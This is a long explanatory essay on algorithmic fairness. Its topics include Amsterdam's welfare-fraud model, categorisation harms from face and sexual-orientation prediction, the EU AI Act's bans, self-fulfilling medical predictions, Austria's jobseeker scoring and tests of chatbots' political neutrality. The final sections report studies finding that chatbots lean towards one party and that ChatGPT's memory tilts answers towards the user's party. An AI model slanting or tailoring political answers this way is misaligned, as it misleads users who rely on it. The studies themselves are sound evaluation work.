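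The outside audit can't settle the matter either. European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and city officials ran them and sent back totals. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, this was the first such arrangement the journalists knew of. They had to trust the totals, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. The city also couldn't reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's own bias report by more than rounding could explain. The totals covered eight characteristics, such as gender and Dutch citizenship, one at a time, so they can't show whether de Zwart was right about women with a migration background.

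### Are algorithms easier to correct than people?

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, who by the city's own figures wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept because abandoning the model also meant keeping a biased process. In October 2023, the city had argued that well-designed algorithms can be more objective than staff, and that human bias is at least as hard to detect as bias in algorithms (*Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, a letter from Gemeente Amsterdam to the local audit office).

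In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) makes the general case by comparing two studies he co-wrote. In one, researchers spent months sending employers fictitious CVs and found that applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The other, on the care-management algorithm, needed only a statistical analysis. It led to a correction, whereas nobody has a reliable way to change the minds of thousands of hiring managers.

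There is also evidence that algorithms can make better decisions than people. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' bail decisions with a model's predictions. In a simulation, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in an American city who could overrule a risk score. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. The other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or money troubles. Human review can therefore improve on a model, but whether it does depends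 heavily on the reviewer.

The Amsterdam case supports the first half of Mullainathan's claim. The developers found the model's bias before it affected anyone, and they learned about the caseworkers' bias mainly because they needed something to compare the model with. They then tried seriously to correct the model. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, points out that nobody tried to correct the caseworkers systematically, and the city has postponed a promised report on their biases several times.

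The second half, that bias in algorithms is easier to fix, looks less secure. Changing Smart Check was easy, but the change didn't produce equal treatment when the city used it. The care-management researchers could switch to a better target, but Amsterdam's developers had only the judgements of investigators and no independent record of which applications deserved suspicion. Even in the health case, the researchers measured the 84% improvement on existing records, the same kind of test Smart Check had passed before the city used it.

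Critics also reply that outsiders seldom get to examine these systems. Mullainathan's optimism depends on regulation that the United States didn't have, with stored data and trained auditors. In Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019), Cathy O'Neil, who audits AI systems, objects that citizens have no power to examine them. Evidence from Europe mostly supports her. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations of deployed public systems exist. The CV experiment was slow, but it didn't need employers' consent. If an agency refuses to share its model and records, an outsider may learn less about the model than about a hiring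 manager.

Access would not resolve the objections of critics who doubt that cities should build such models at all. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too, but thought the city should have dealt with rising living costs and the paperwork it demanded. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such an algorithm could make as many mistakes as Smart Check, but a false positive might mean an unnecessary letter about benefits instead of a visit from an investigator.

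## How correct classification can still do harm

Suppose the delivery company's scheduling software correctly infers from a driver's requests for time off that she is pregnant, and alerts her manager before she has told anyone. She may lose a promotion over it, and even if she doesn't, she has lost the chance to decide who finds out and when. Amsterdam's developers spent most of their effort on wrong flags, but people can also suffer categorisation harm, which comes from putting someone in a category, or from using the category at all, whether or not the person belongs in it. Comparing error rates won't reveal this harm, because it doesn't depend on errors.

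### Finding people who have reason to hide

In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a study of a program they had trained on photographs from a dating site. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, it picked out the gay man 81% of the time. For women the figure was 71%. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. In their example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, the 100 men with the highest scores included 47 of the 70. Being wrong about more than half the people it flags would make the program poor evidence in a fair trial, but more than 60 countries still criminalise gay sex, and an official in one of them might consider such a list good enough to act on.

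Blaise Agüera y Arcas and other critics replied that the program had probably picked up on make-up, glasses and the angle of selfies rather than the shape of people's faces. That may well be true, but a man identified as gay by his glasses is in as much danger as one identified by the shape of his face. Sexual orientation can also be predicted without photographs. In 2013 Kosinski and two other colleagues used people's Facebook likes to tell gay men from straight men in 88% of cases, although fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay. A man can choose not to mention that he is gay, but hardly anyone could work out which bands and brands to stop liking in order to hide it.

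Governments have used such tools against minorities. The New York Times reported in 2019 that police in the Chinese city of Sanmenxia had run a system that checked 500,000 times in a month whether residents were Uyghurs.

Face recognition can serve repression without sorting people into groups. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of a detained protester. Police correctly identified him from pictures online and arrested him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him for not giving notice of a demonstration. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2023 that the police had used face recognition, and held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

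One defence of the software is that the state does the persecuting, and that police can use the same software to find a missing child. This is a serious argument for general face recognition, because giving it up would leave some crimes unsolved. The argument is much weaker for a program that picks Uyghurs out of a crowd, since it is hard to think of a good purpose that requires one. The software also reduces the labour that persecution takes. A police force that had to rely on informers and clerks could not have made half a million checks in a month.

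### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act treats the two technologies differently. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned "biometric categorisation" systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as their faces, voices or way of walking, in order to infer any of the following:

- race
- political opinions
- trade union membership
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- sex life or sexual orientation

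The ban covers both selling and using such a system in the EU, and a company can't defend itself by showing that its system is accurate. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The list doesn't include sex, age, disability or health, so a company may still sell a program that guesses people's sex from their faces. The Act treats biometric systems that infer sensitive or protected characteristics as high-risk, which brings other duties. The ban also doesn't cover inferring sexual orientation from Facebook likes, because likes aren't biometric data, though data protection law restricts such inferences.

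The ban has exceptions. Developers may label or filter biometric datasets that they acquired lawfully, for example to check whether a collection of portraits includes enough people with dark skin. A feature doesn't count as biometric categorisation if it is only a necessary part of another service, so the ban doesn't cover filters that show shoppers how a pair of glasses would look on them. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The ban also exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The Act's introductory text gives the harmless example of sorting images by hair or eye colour, but the exception itself is vaguer, and a police force could try to apply it more broadly.

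Identifying a particular person, as the Moscow police did, isn't categorisation. A separate rule bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except to look for missing people or victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. These exceptions would not cover a search for someone who had carried a cardboard figure on the metro.

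### Predictions that help to come true

Sometimes a prediction is right because somebody acted on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they stop getting radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients who would benefit most.

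A hypothetical example illustrates what happens to the model's measured accuracy. Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% in the first group and makes no difference in the second, where 70% survive with or without it.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
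| Everyone | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Only fast-growing | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |

AUC is a common measure of how well a model ranks people, and Wang and Kosinski's 81% was a figure of this kind. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. When only patients with slow-growing tumours get radiotherapy, there are 100 survivors and 100 deaths, which makes 10,000 pairs. The model ranks 70 × 70 = 4,900 of them correctly and ties on 4,200, so

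AUC = (4,900 + 2,100) / 10,000 = 0.70

Twenty more patients died under the new policy than under the old one, but the model's AUC rose. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would have kept alive everyone who survived under the old policy and spared 100 people the side effects. A centre that compared the three policies by AUC would choose the one with the most deaths.

A helpful model can look as if it has failed. Suppose a model sorts patients into two groups of equal size, and 40% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group have heart attacks. A clinic that previously treated neither group starts giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer, and a manager who watched only that figure might withdraw the model.

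Checking a model's calibration reveals that something has changed. The cancer model was trained on patients who had all received radiotherapy, so it predicts 50% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 30% of these patients now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. But a model that saves lives also loses its calibration, so somebody still has to check whether patients did better or worse. Retraining the cancer model would make matters worse. The new model would predict 30% survival and be perfectly calibrated again, and no recent record would show that radiotherapy could have saved some of those patients.

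The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or nobody. The same thing happened in simulations without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC of a harmful model sometimes rose by more than 0.1. There is also some evidence from hospitals. In 2001 Kyra Becker and colleagues found that the level of medical support was the best predictor of how patients fared after a brain haemorrhage. They warned that withdrawing support from patients whom doctors expect to do badly biases the models that predict their outcomes.

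The cancer model predicted survival with radiotherapy, and the centre used it to decide who should go without. For that decision, the centre needed to know how much each patient would benefit, as in the care programme's choice between Ana and Ben. One could object that the fault lay in the treatment rule rather than the prediction, since doctors do sometimes need to know that a patient will probably die whatever they do, so that they can spare the patient a miserable and useless treatment. That is a fair point, but the model didn't identify those patients.

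Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving the model to some caregivers and not others, then comparing how their patients do. They point out that American and European drug regulators' guidance on monitoring such models focuses on predictive performance, which improved in the table above as more people died.

### Austria's jobseekers

Accurate predictions can also carry an existing disadvantage into a new decision. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to score jobseekers across the country from January 2021. Bachberger-Strolz, in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, traces the idea to about 2015, when unemployment was rising and the budget for helping people into work wasn't keeping up. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, describe the model they developed for the service. It sorted people into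 three groups:

- **High prospects:** a chance above 66% of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months.
- **Low prospects:** a chance below 25% of at least 180 days of work in the next two years.
- **Medium prospects:** everyone else.

The service intended to give the medium group the most support, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. People with high prospects would get less, since they would probably find work anyway. Accounts differ on what the low group would get. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues write in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2025) that the service would pass these people to outside providers and give them none of its own support measures. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that they could still use 90 to 95% of the measures, but not expensive specialist training.

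The published formula for the seven-month forecast has the same form as the CV tool's. Some of its weights are

z = 0.10 − 0.14 if a woman − 0.15 if she has caring duties − 0.70 if aged 50 or over − 0.67 if in poor health + …

A young Austrian man who has little schooling, has worked steadily in services and lives in one of the best districts for jobs gets a score of 52%. A woman with the same background gets 49%, or 45% if she looks after someone. The man would still get 52% if he looked after someone, because the model counted caring duties only for women.

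The service's spokesperson, Beate Sprenger, defended the model to the journalist Gress by saying that it reflects the real situation on the labour market. By the service's own figures, it did so about equally well for both sexes. These are the results for people with complete records at the start of a spell of unemployment:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High prospects | 39% | 21% |
| Medium prospects | 58% | 74% |
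| Low prospects | 3% | 5% |
| Correct forecasts, high group | 80% | 80% |
| Correct forecasts, low group | 85% | 84% |

Critics answered that if employers treat women unfairly, a model that reproduces the result will be unfair too. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman has developed a similar argument. In 1997 Hellman wrote about American insurers that charged battered women more, or refused to cover them, because they really were more likely to be injured. Hellman later argued that people have a duty not to compound an earlier injustice by making it the reason for a further disadvantage. An employment service that withheld training from a mother because employers avoid mothers would compound an injustice in this way, even if its forecast were accurate.

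The best argument for the service is that a forecast doesn't determine how to spend the money. An agency that wants to help disadvantaged people has to know who they are, and it could use the same scores to give carers more. The lower weight for women would have moved some of them into the medium group, which had the most support. For example, a young man from another EU country with an apprenticeship, a steady record in manufacturing and a home in one of the best districts scores 67%, which puts him in the high group, while a woman with the same record scores 64% and goes into the medium group.

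But at the low end of the scale, a lower score means less help, and people were more likely to be in the low group the longer they had been unemployed. The group contained 4% of people with complete records at the start of unemployment, 45% of those still out of work after a year and 65% of those still out of work after two years. If less support makes it harder to find a job, the forecast helps bring about the outcome it predicts. The model also estimated only people's prospects, not how much training would improve them.

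The model may also have been too inaccurate for this to count as harm without error. Achterhold and colleagues tested it on data about young jobseekers in Vienna and found that it misclassified more than 30% of them. It tended to put women wrongly in the *high* group, so they would have missed support they needed. Someone reading the published weights would expect almost the opposite. Young people often have short or patchy records, so the results may not hold for older jobseekers.

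The system never became compulsory. Austria's data protection authority banned it in August 2020, arguing that it had no proper legal basis and that advisers might simply adopt the score. A court lifted the ban that December, but Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that judgment. On 1 September 2025 the lower court ruled for the service again because advisers made the final decision and could override the score, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The authority could still try an extraordinary appeal.

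The service won the case, but VOL.AT reports that it had already deleted the system and its data in 2020, losing work worth about €2.5 million, and that its head said it would not revive the project. The case was about data protection, so the ruling doesn't settle whether it was fair to count caring duties only against women.

### Who decides someone's gender

Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* that it would not be enough for the companies in *Gender Shades* to make fewer mistakes about darker-skinned women. They call a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, including how others recognise it. In their view, every gender prediction does this to some degree, even a correct one.

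They argue that a program that classifies a woman's gender from her face may be right, but it still treats her gender as something outsiders can establish without asking her. It also strengthens the expectation that women look a certain way. And if the program has only two labels, it has no correct one for a nonbinary person, just as the program with three classes for employment gaps had none for a carer. A person can argue with a colleague who makes a wrong assumption, and the colleague may learn from it, but the program's assumptions stay the same until the developer changes them.

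Yet researchers often need this information. US law has barred many lenders from collecting it, so some studies of discrimination have to estimate it. Dong and Wang reconcile the two positions by separating legitimacy (whether a prediction deserves authority) from validity (whether it measures what it should). If an oppressive state used an algorithm that accurately identified the people it wanted to mistreat, the predictions would be valid but not legitimate.

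Estimates of gender can be valid because much sexism depends on how people appear to others. A recruiter who marks down CVs with women's names is reacting to the name, not the applicant's gender identity, so a researcher measuring that bias needs to know which gender recruiters infer from each name. Dong and Wang follow the writer Julia Serano in calling this traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity. Serano also describes oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms. Estimates are poorly suited to measuring it and add to the harm, because they repeat the assumption that anyone can tell a person's gender.

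So Dong and Wang would allow such estimates only for studying groups, and only when the study has a real benefit and no reasonable alternative exists. Researchers should first see whether they can link their data to records in which people stated their own gender. If they can't, they should estimate something narrow, such as "perceived gender based on a CV", because a recruiter might take a woman called Alex for a man on paper but not at the interview. They should then check the estimates by asking recruiters.

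They should also keep the probabilities instead of giving each person a label. Suppose recruiters take 40% of applicants called Alex to be women. If 100 people called Alex apply, a program that gives each the more likely label will count no women, while one that adds up the probabilities will count 40 without having to decide which applicants they are.

The harm also varies with the case. When a researcher counts how many computer-generated pictures of doctors look like men, no real person can be misgendered, though the count still relies on ideas of what men look like. Using face analysis to measure women's screen time in films does involve real people, and Dong and Wang suggest that identifying the actors and looking up their biographies would probably give more valid results.

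A critic might object that a definition that makes every gender prediction illegitimate fails to distinguish a careful study of lending from a camera that controls entry to a public toilet. Dong and Wang reply that illegitimacy comes in degrees. They draw on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that any restriction of a right needs a justification but only an unjustified one violates the right. That reply is reasonable, but it makes weighing the benefits the main task. People guess each other's gender all day, and most want others to guess right. Some predictions also help people. A blind person may want a phone to describe a photograph, and some transgender people feel affirmed when a program recognises them as they wish. Dong and Wang acknowledge such benefits but leave them for others to assess. Their argument seems strongest where a company could easily have asked people their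 gender but chose to predict it.

### Being treated as a type

Some philosophers think that judging someone by their group can be wrong even if it exposes nobody and leads to no bad decision. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu discusses someone who concludes from statistics that a diner will tip badly because of his race. Basu holds that this belief wrongs the diner even if he does tip badly. People care what others think of them as well as how others act, and in a society shaped by racism the evidence itself may support racist beliefs.

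The usual objection is that people can't choose their beliefs and ought to follow the evidence, so asking the waiter to ignore good statistics is asking for self-deception. Basu answers that moral considerations also bear on what someone should believe. This resembles Rudner's argument that a scientist should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. The waiter doesn't have to believe that the diner will tip well, and could wait and see.

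It is doubtful whether the argument applies to a model, which may have no beliefs in the relevant sense. But a manager who sees a score of 0.55 and thinks "she won't last" has formed a belief about a particular person from other people's records.

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Hellman argues instead that a distinction is wrong if it demeans people, which means that someone with some power over them treats them as having lower moral worth. It doesn't matter whether the distinction is accurate or what the intention behind it was. A head teacher may seat pupils with surnames from A to M on one side of the hall and the rest on the other. Seating Black pupils on one side and white pupils on the other would be wrong even if the seats were equally good, because of what separating people by race has meant. Hellman's account explains why a photo program that labels Black people as gorillas,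 as Google's did in 2015, does a kind of harm that an error rate doesn't capture. On her account, it would also be wrong to apply ImageNet's label "loser" to a man who had lost everything.

Hellman's account depends on what a practice means, and people often disagree about that. It also does little to explain what is wrong with a classification that ruins someone's life without demeaning anybody. A lender that rejected people because of a meaningless pattern in their phone use might demean no one, but the rejected borrowers would still have reason to complain.

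Frederick Schauer defended judging people by group evidence at length in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that supposedly individual evidence also relies on generalisation. A driving examiner passes a learner who parks neatly and stops at the lights, because most learners who do this go on to drive safely. At the time, American rules made airline pilots retire at 60, though many could have flown safely for years longer. Schauer thought such a rule could be fair, since testing each pilot also produces mistakes and may be influenced by the tester's prejudices. Doctors and insurers couldn't work without generalising, and a care programme that refused to generalise would have to turn away sick people at random.

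This refutes the view that everyone has a right to be judged without statistics. It also weakens the objection to Hedden's coins that a risk score merely describes other people with similar records, because an interviewer's impression does much the same. But Schauer accepted that a society may have good reason to ignore race even where it is informative, partly because people tend to give it too much weight. At an airport, ignoring race might mean searching more passengers and making everyone wait a little longer. So his argument doesn't refute Hellman's, because some categories may be unacceptable even though all decisions rely on categories.

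Categories can also change the people in them. Ian Hacking called this "making up people", and described how people's responses to a classification eventually force experts to revise it. In his best-known example, psychiatrists in the 1970s began to diagnose multiple personality more often. Early patients typically had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, as patients, therapists and television producers learned from each other what the condition was like. Hacking thought a new way to be unwell had become available to the patients, not that they were pretending.

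Dong and Wang describe something similar with gender classification software. Some transgender people use it to check whether strangers will see them as they wish, and may then change how they look to get the classification they want. A jobseeker who learns that a computer rates her prospects as low might likewise stop applying. In both cases, the classification would then seem more accurate.

Such effects aren't always harmful. A diagnosis of autism has helped many people understand themselves, find others like them and argue with their doctors about what the word should mean. Gay people took a category that doctors and police had used against them and built a political movement on it. But people can only respond this way to a label they know about. The driver doesn't know that her manager has learned of her pregnancy, so she can't contest the label, though she may notice that the good routes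 now go to someone else.

### What better accuracy would change

Better accuracy makes things worse for people in hiding. In a city of a million people, 10,000 might belong to a persecuted minority. A crude program that finds 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would give the police a list of 6,000 members of the minority and 49,500 other people. A much more accurate program that finds 99% and wrongly flags 0.1% would list 9,900 members of the minority and 990 other people. It would expose 3,900 more members of the minority and wrongly flag 48,510 fewer people from the majority, who might otherwise have complained about the program and had some chance of getting it withdrawn.

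It would not have helped the patients with fast-growing tumours, whose deaths made the model look more accurate. A different prediction, a better estimate of how radiotherapy would affect each patient, would have helped them.

In Austria, better accuracy would have helped the people who were going to find work anyway, about one in seven of the low group, but not a mother whose low score was correct because employers avoid mothers. Developers who want a more accurate forecast also have a reason to add any detail that predicts such prejudice, so the scores could reflect it more closely.

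A more accurate gender classifier would misgender fewer people. But officials would probably also trust it more, so anyone it still misgendered would find it harder to convince them of the mistake. Hellman's complaint applies however accurate the classifier is, because a demeaning category also demeans the people who are correctly placed in it.

More information about each person can reduce the need to rely on group averages, which would partly address Basu's concern. A company that knows only that a driver is 30 and recently married may treat her as someone likely to take maternity leave. With enough data on her absences, purchases and movements, it could stop guessing, but it would then also know she was pregnant before she had told anyone.

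## Testing whether a language model is politically neutral

Testing a chatbot's politics requires a standard other than accuracy, because nobody can look up the right answer to a question about abortion the way investigators can look into the cases a welfare model flags. Researchers have tried several standards. The choice between them now matters commercially, because the US government has made political neutrality a condition of selling it a language model.

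### The US order and the contracts

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". That December, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply it. This memorandum, known as M-26-04, quotes the order's two principles:

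- **Truth-seeking:** a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

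A user who asks for a speech against gun control has prompted the judgement, so the model may write it. The exception also seems to let a developer build in a point of view if it tells users about it. The rule for developers applies only to what they do intentionally, so it may not cover a lean that a model picked up from its training text or from the people who rated its answers.

Agencies must ask vendors for at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a summary of the training, known risks and test results), guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. For some uses, they may also ask for the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and the results of the vendor's bias tests. The memorandum doesn't prescribe a test or a pass mark. Vought advises agencies not to demand a model's weights. Agencies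 had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memorandum lapses after two years unless renewed.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff, makes this a contract requirement. By default, a contractor's system must not systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This is stricter than the order because it also covers unintentional bias. Contractors must test for bias, repeat the tests every year and pay to fix any problems the government finds. If they don't, the department can withhold payment. The clause doesn't yet cover contracts with outside organisations to run sites such as the national laboratories. It also leaves unclear who writes the tests, which it describes as contractor-provided, government-approved and government-defined.

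### Questionnaires and paired requests

The simplest test is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. People who take the Political Compass, online since 2001, rate how far they agree with 62 statements. Their answers place them on two scales from −10 to +10, one from left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. A model counts as neutral on this test if it scores close to the centre of both scales.

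Most models score on the libertarian left, but Debevc and colleagues found that a model's position shifts with the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format. They also worked out how the website calculates its scores. Random answers would on average score exactly in the centre, so a small model that barely understands the statements can look moderate.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of even-handedness that uses 1,350 pairs of matched requests on 150 topics. A pair might ask for one essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and one in favour of the Republicans'. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

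| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic designed this test, trains its models to do well by the same standard, and used one of them as the grader. It has published the requests and the grading instructions, though, and the grader did not put Claude first. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the pairs, and the two graders agreed 92% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds. If each grader called 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they would still agree on

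0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

The score also doesn't show which party a model favours. A model that scores 95% has treated about 68 of the 1,350 pairs unevenly, and it would get the same score whether all 68 favoured the Democrats or half favoured each party.

### Essays, arguments and votes

People often ask political questions without taking a side, and the Washington Post tested how chatbots answer them. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that the newspaper used more than two dozen questions developed by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, and checked whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) lists the six chatbots tested as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya. Gemini gave both sides in more than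 90% of its answers. *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) reports that the model behind ChatGPT leaned left 80% of the time and gave right-leaning arguments alone just once. Even Grok, which its owner Elon Musk promotes as an alternative to liberal chatbots, used left-leaning arguments more often on average.

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a Swedish team (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) got different results by asking for pieces of writing. Before the September 2026 election, the team had six models write essays, speeches, press releases and social media posts about 107 proposals, most of them from popular voting-advice quizzes. Another model labelled each of the roughly 148,000 texts on a scale from entirely for the proposal (+2) to entirely against it (−2). GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals.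 Grok did so on nine, and on 50 it mostly wrote text that argued only in favour.

Much of that support probably came from the wording of the requests. Each request had a neutral, positive and negative version, but the researchers' example of a neutral one asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites an argument in favor. No model mostly opposed any proposal in the neutral version. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's gender recognition law. These proposals point in opposite political directions, so the five models seem to have supported whatever the request proposed. Grok's scores of −0.46 and +1.92 were consistently conservative. It was also far more willing than the others to argue that teachers and health workers should have to report undocumented migrants.

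Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarises the study for the press. All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically significant. Even a larger difference would have been hard to interpret, because the quizzes recorded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, while a balanced text scored 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would therefore come out closest to whichever party gave the fewest extreme answers. The researchers also haven't finished checking the labels against human judgement.

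In October 2026, the research team Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American elections, three times each, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the counts.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Chose a Democrat or a Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Of these, chose the Democrat | 1,082 (97%) | 86 (8%) |
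| Of these, chose the Republican | 29 (3%) | 952 (92%) |

The percentages leave out the refusals. GPT chose the Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok chose the Republican in 66% of all its answers.

Convovo reached the models through the connection software developers use, with web search on. The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined the same question, so ordinary users would not have seen these answers. The results also changed when the team switched off web search and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections, and GPT did so in 43. Because the team made both changes at once, nobody can tell which one mattered.

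The question also gave the models no information about the voter. In a test on Japanese politics, *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* found that changing a voter's stance on one issue moved the models' party recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing the voter's sex or region moved them by 7 points at most. A model that matches people to parties by their stated views could be serving them well, whichever party it names, but a model that knows nothing about their views has to base its choice on something else.

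### Other languages and other wordings

Most of these tests use one language and only a few wordings. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) varied both. In it, 11 models wrote about 14 topics in 16 languages. On each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten on the subject without taking a side. A program learned to distinguish each model's arguments for the position from its arguments against it, then placed the neutral passages between them on a scale from −1 to +1.

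This avoids having to define the political centre or judge whether a passage is left-wing. The researchers check whether a neutral passage about immigration is closer to the model's own case for immigration or its own case against, and whether that changes when the model is asked in Thai. Comparing languages would not reveal a lean that was the same in all of them.

They then divided the variation in the neutral passages by its source.

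| Source | Share of all variation |
|---|---|
| Differences between requests on the same topic, in the same language, to the same model | 88% |
| Language, mostly in combination with topic | 7.4% |
| Topic | about 3% |
| Model | about 1.4% |

The language of the request mattered about five times as much as the choice of model, but both mattered far less than the wording of the request. The passages differed because the requests asked for different genres, angles and phrasings. Random sampling doesn't explain the 88%, because the share stayed the same when the researchers switched it off.

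Language did not produce a consistent lean across topics either. A language that moved the models one way on gender could move them the other way on democracy, so a single adjustment could not correct for it. Some of the effect may also come from the translations, since the study used only one set. Replacing one word in a request with a near-synonym moved the neutral passages a little over half as far as changing the language did.

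For anyone who wants to test a model, the 88% is the most important figure. If the same split holds for the tester's own questions, then when they average over n wordings, the share of the differences between averages that reflects the model, language and topic is

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.88 / n)

That is 12% with one wording, 58% with ten and 87% with fifty. A screenshot of one slanted answer is therefore very weak evidence about the model, though many complaints about chatbots begin with one.

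### Users whom the chatbot remembers

ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton study by the Algorithms+Elections Project, tested this with 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, the users installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies, given no indication of which answers used memory, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

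ChatGPT never gives quite the same answer twice, so a difference between two answers doesn't prove that memory caused it. The researchers therefore calculated

effect of memory = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers without memory

If two answers without memory typically differ by 0.5 points, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6, memory accounts for the extra 0.1, which is roughly the measured effect. On average, memory also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, or a little under a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

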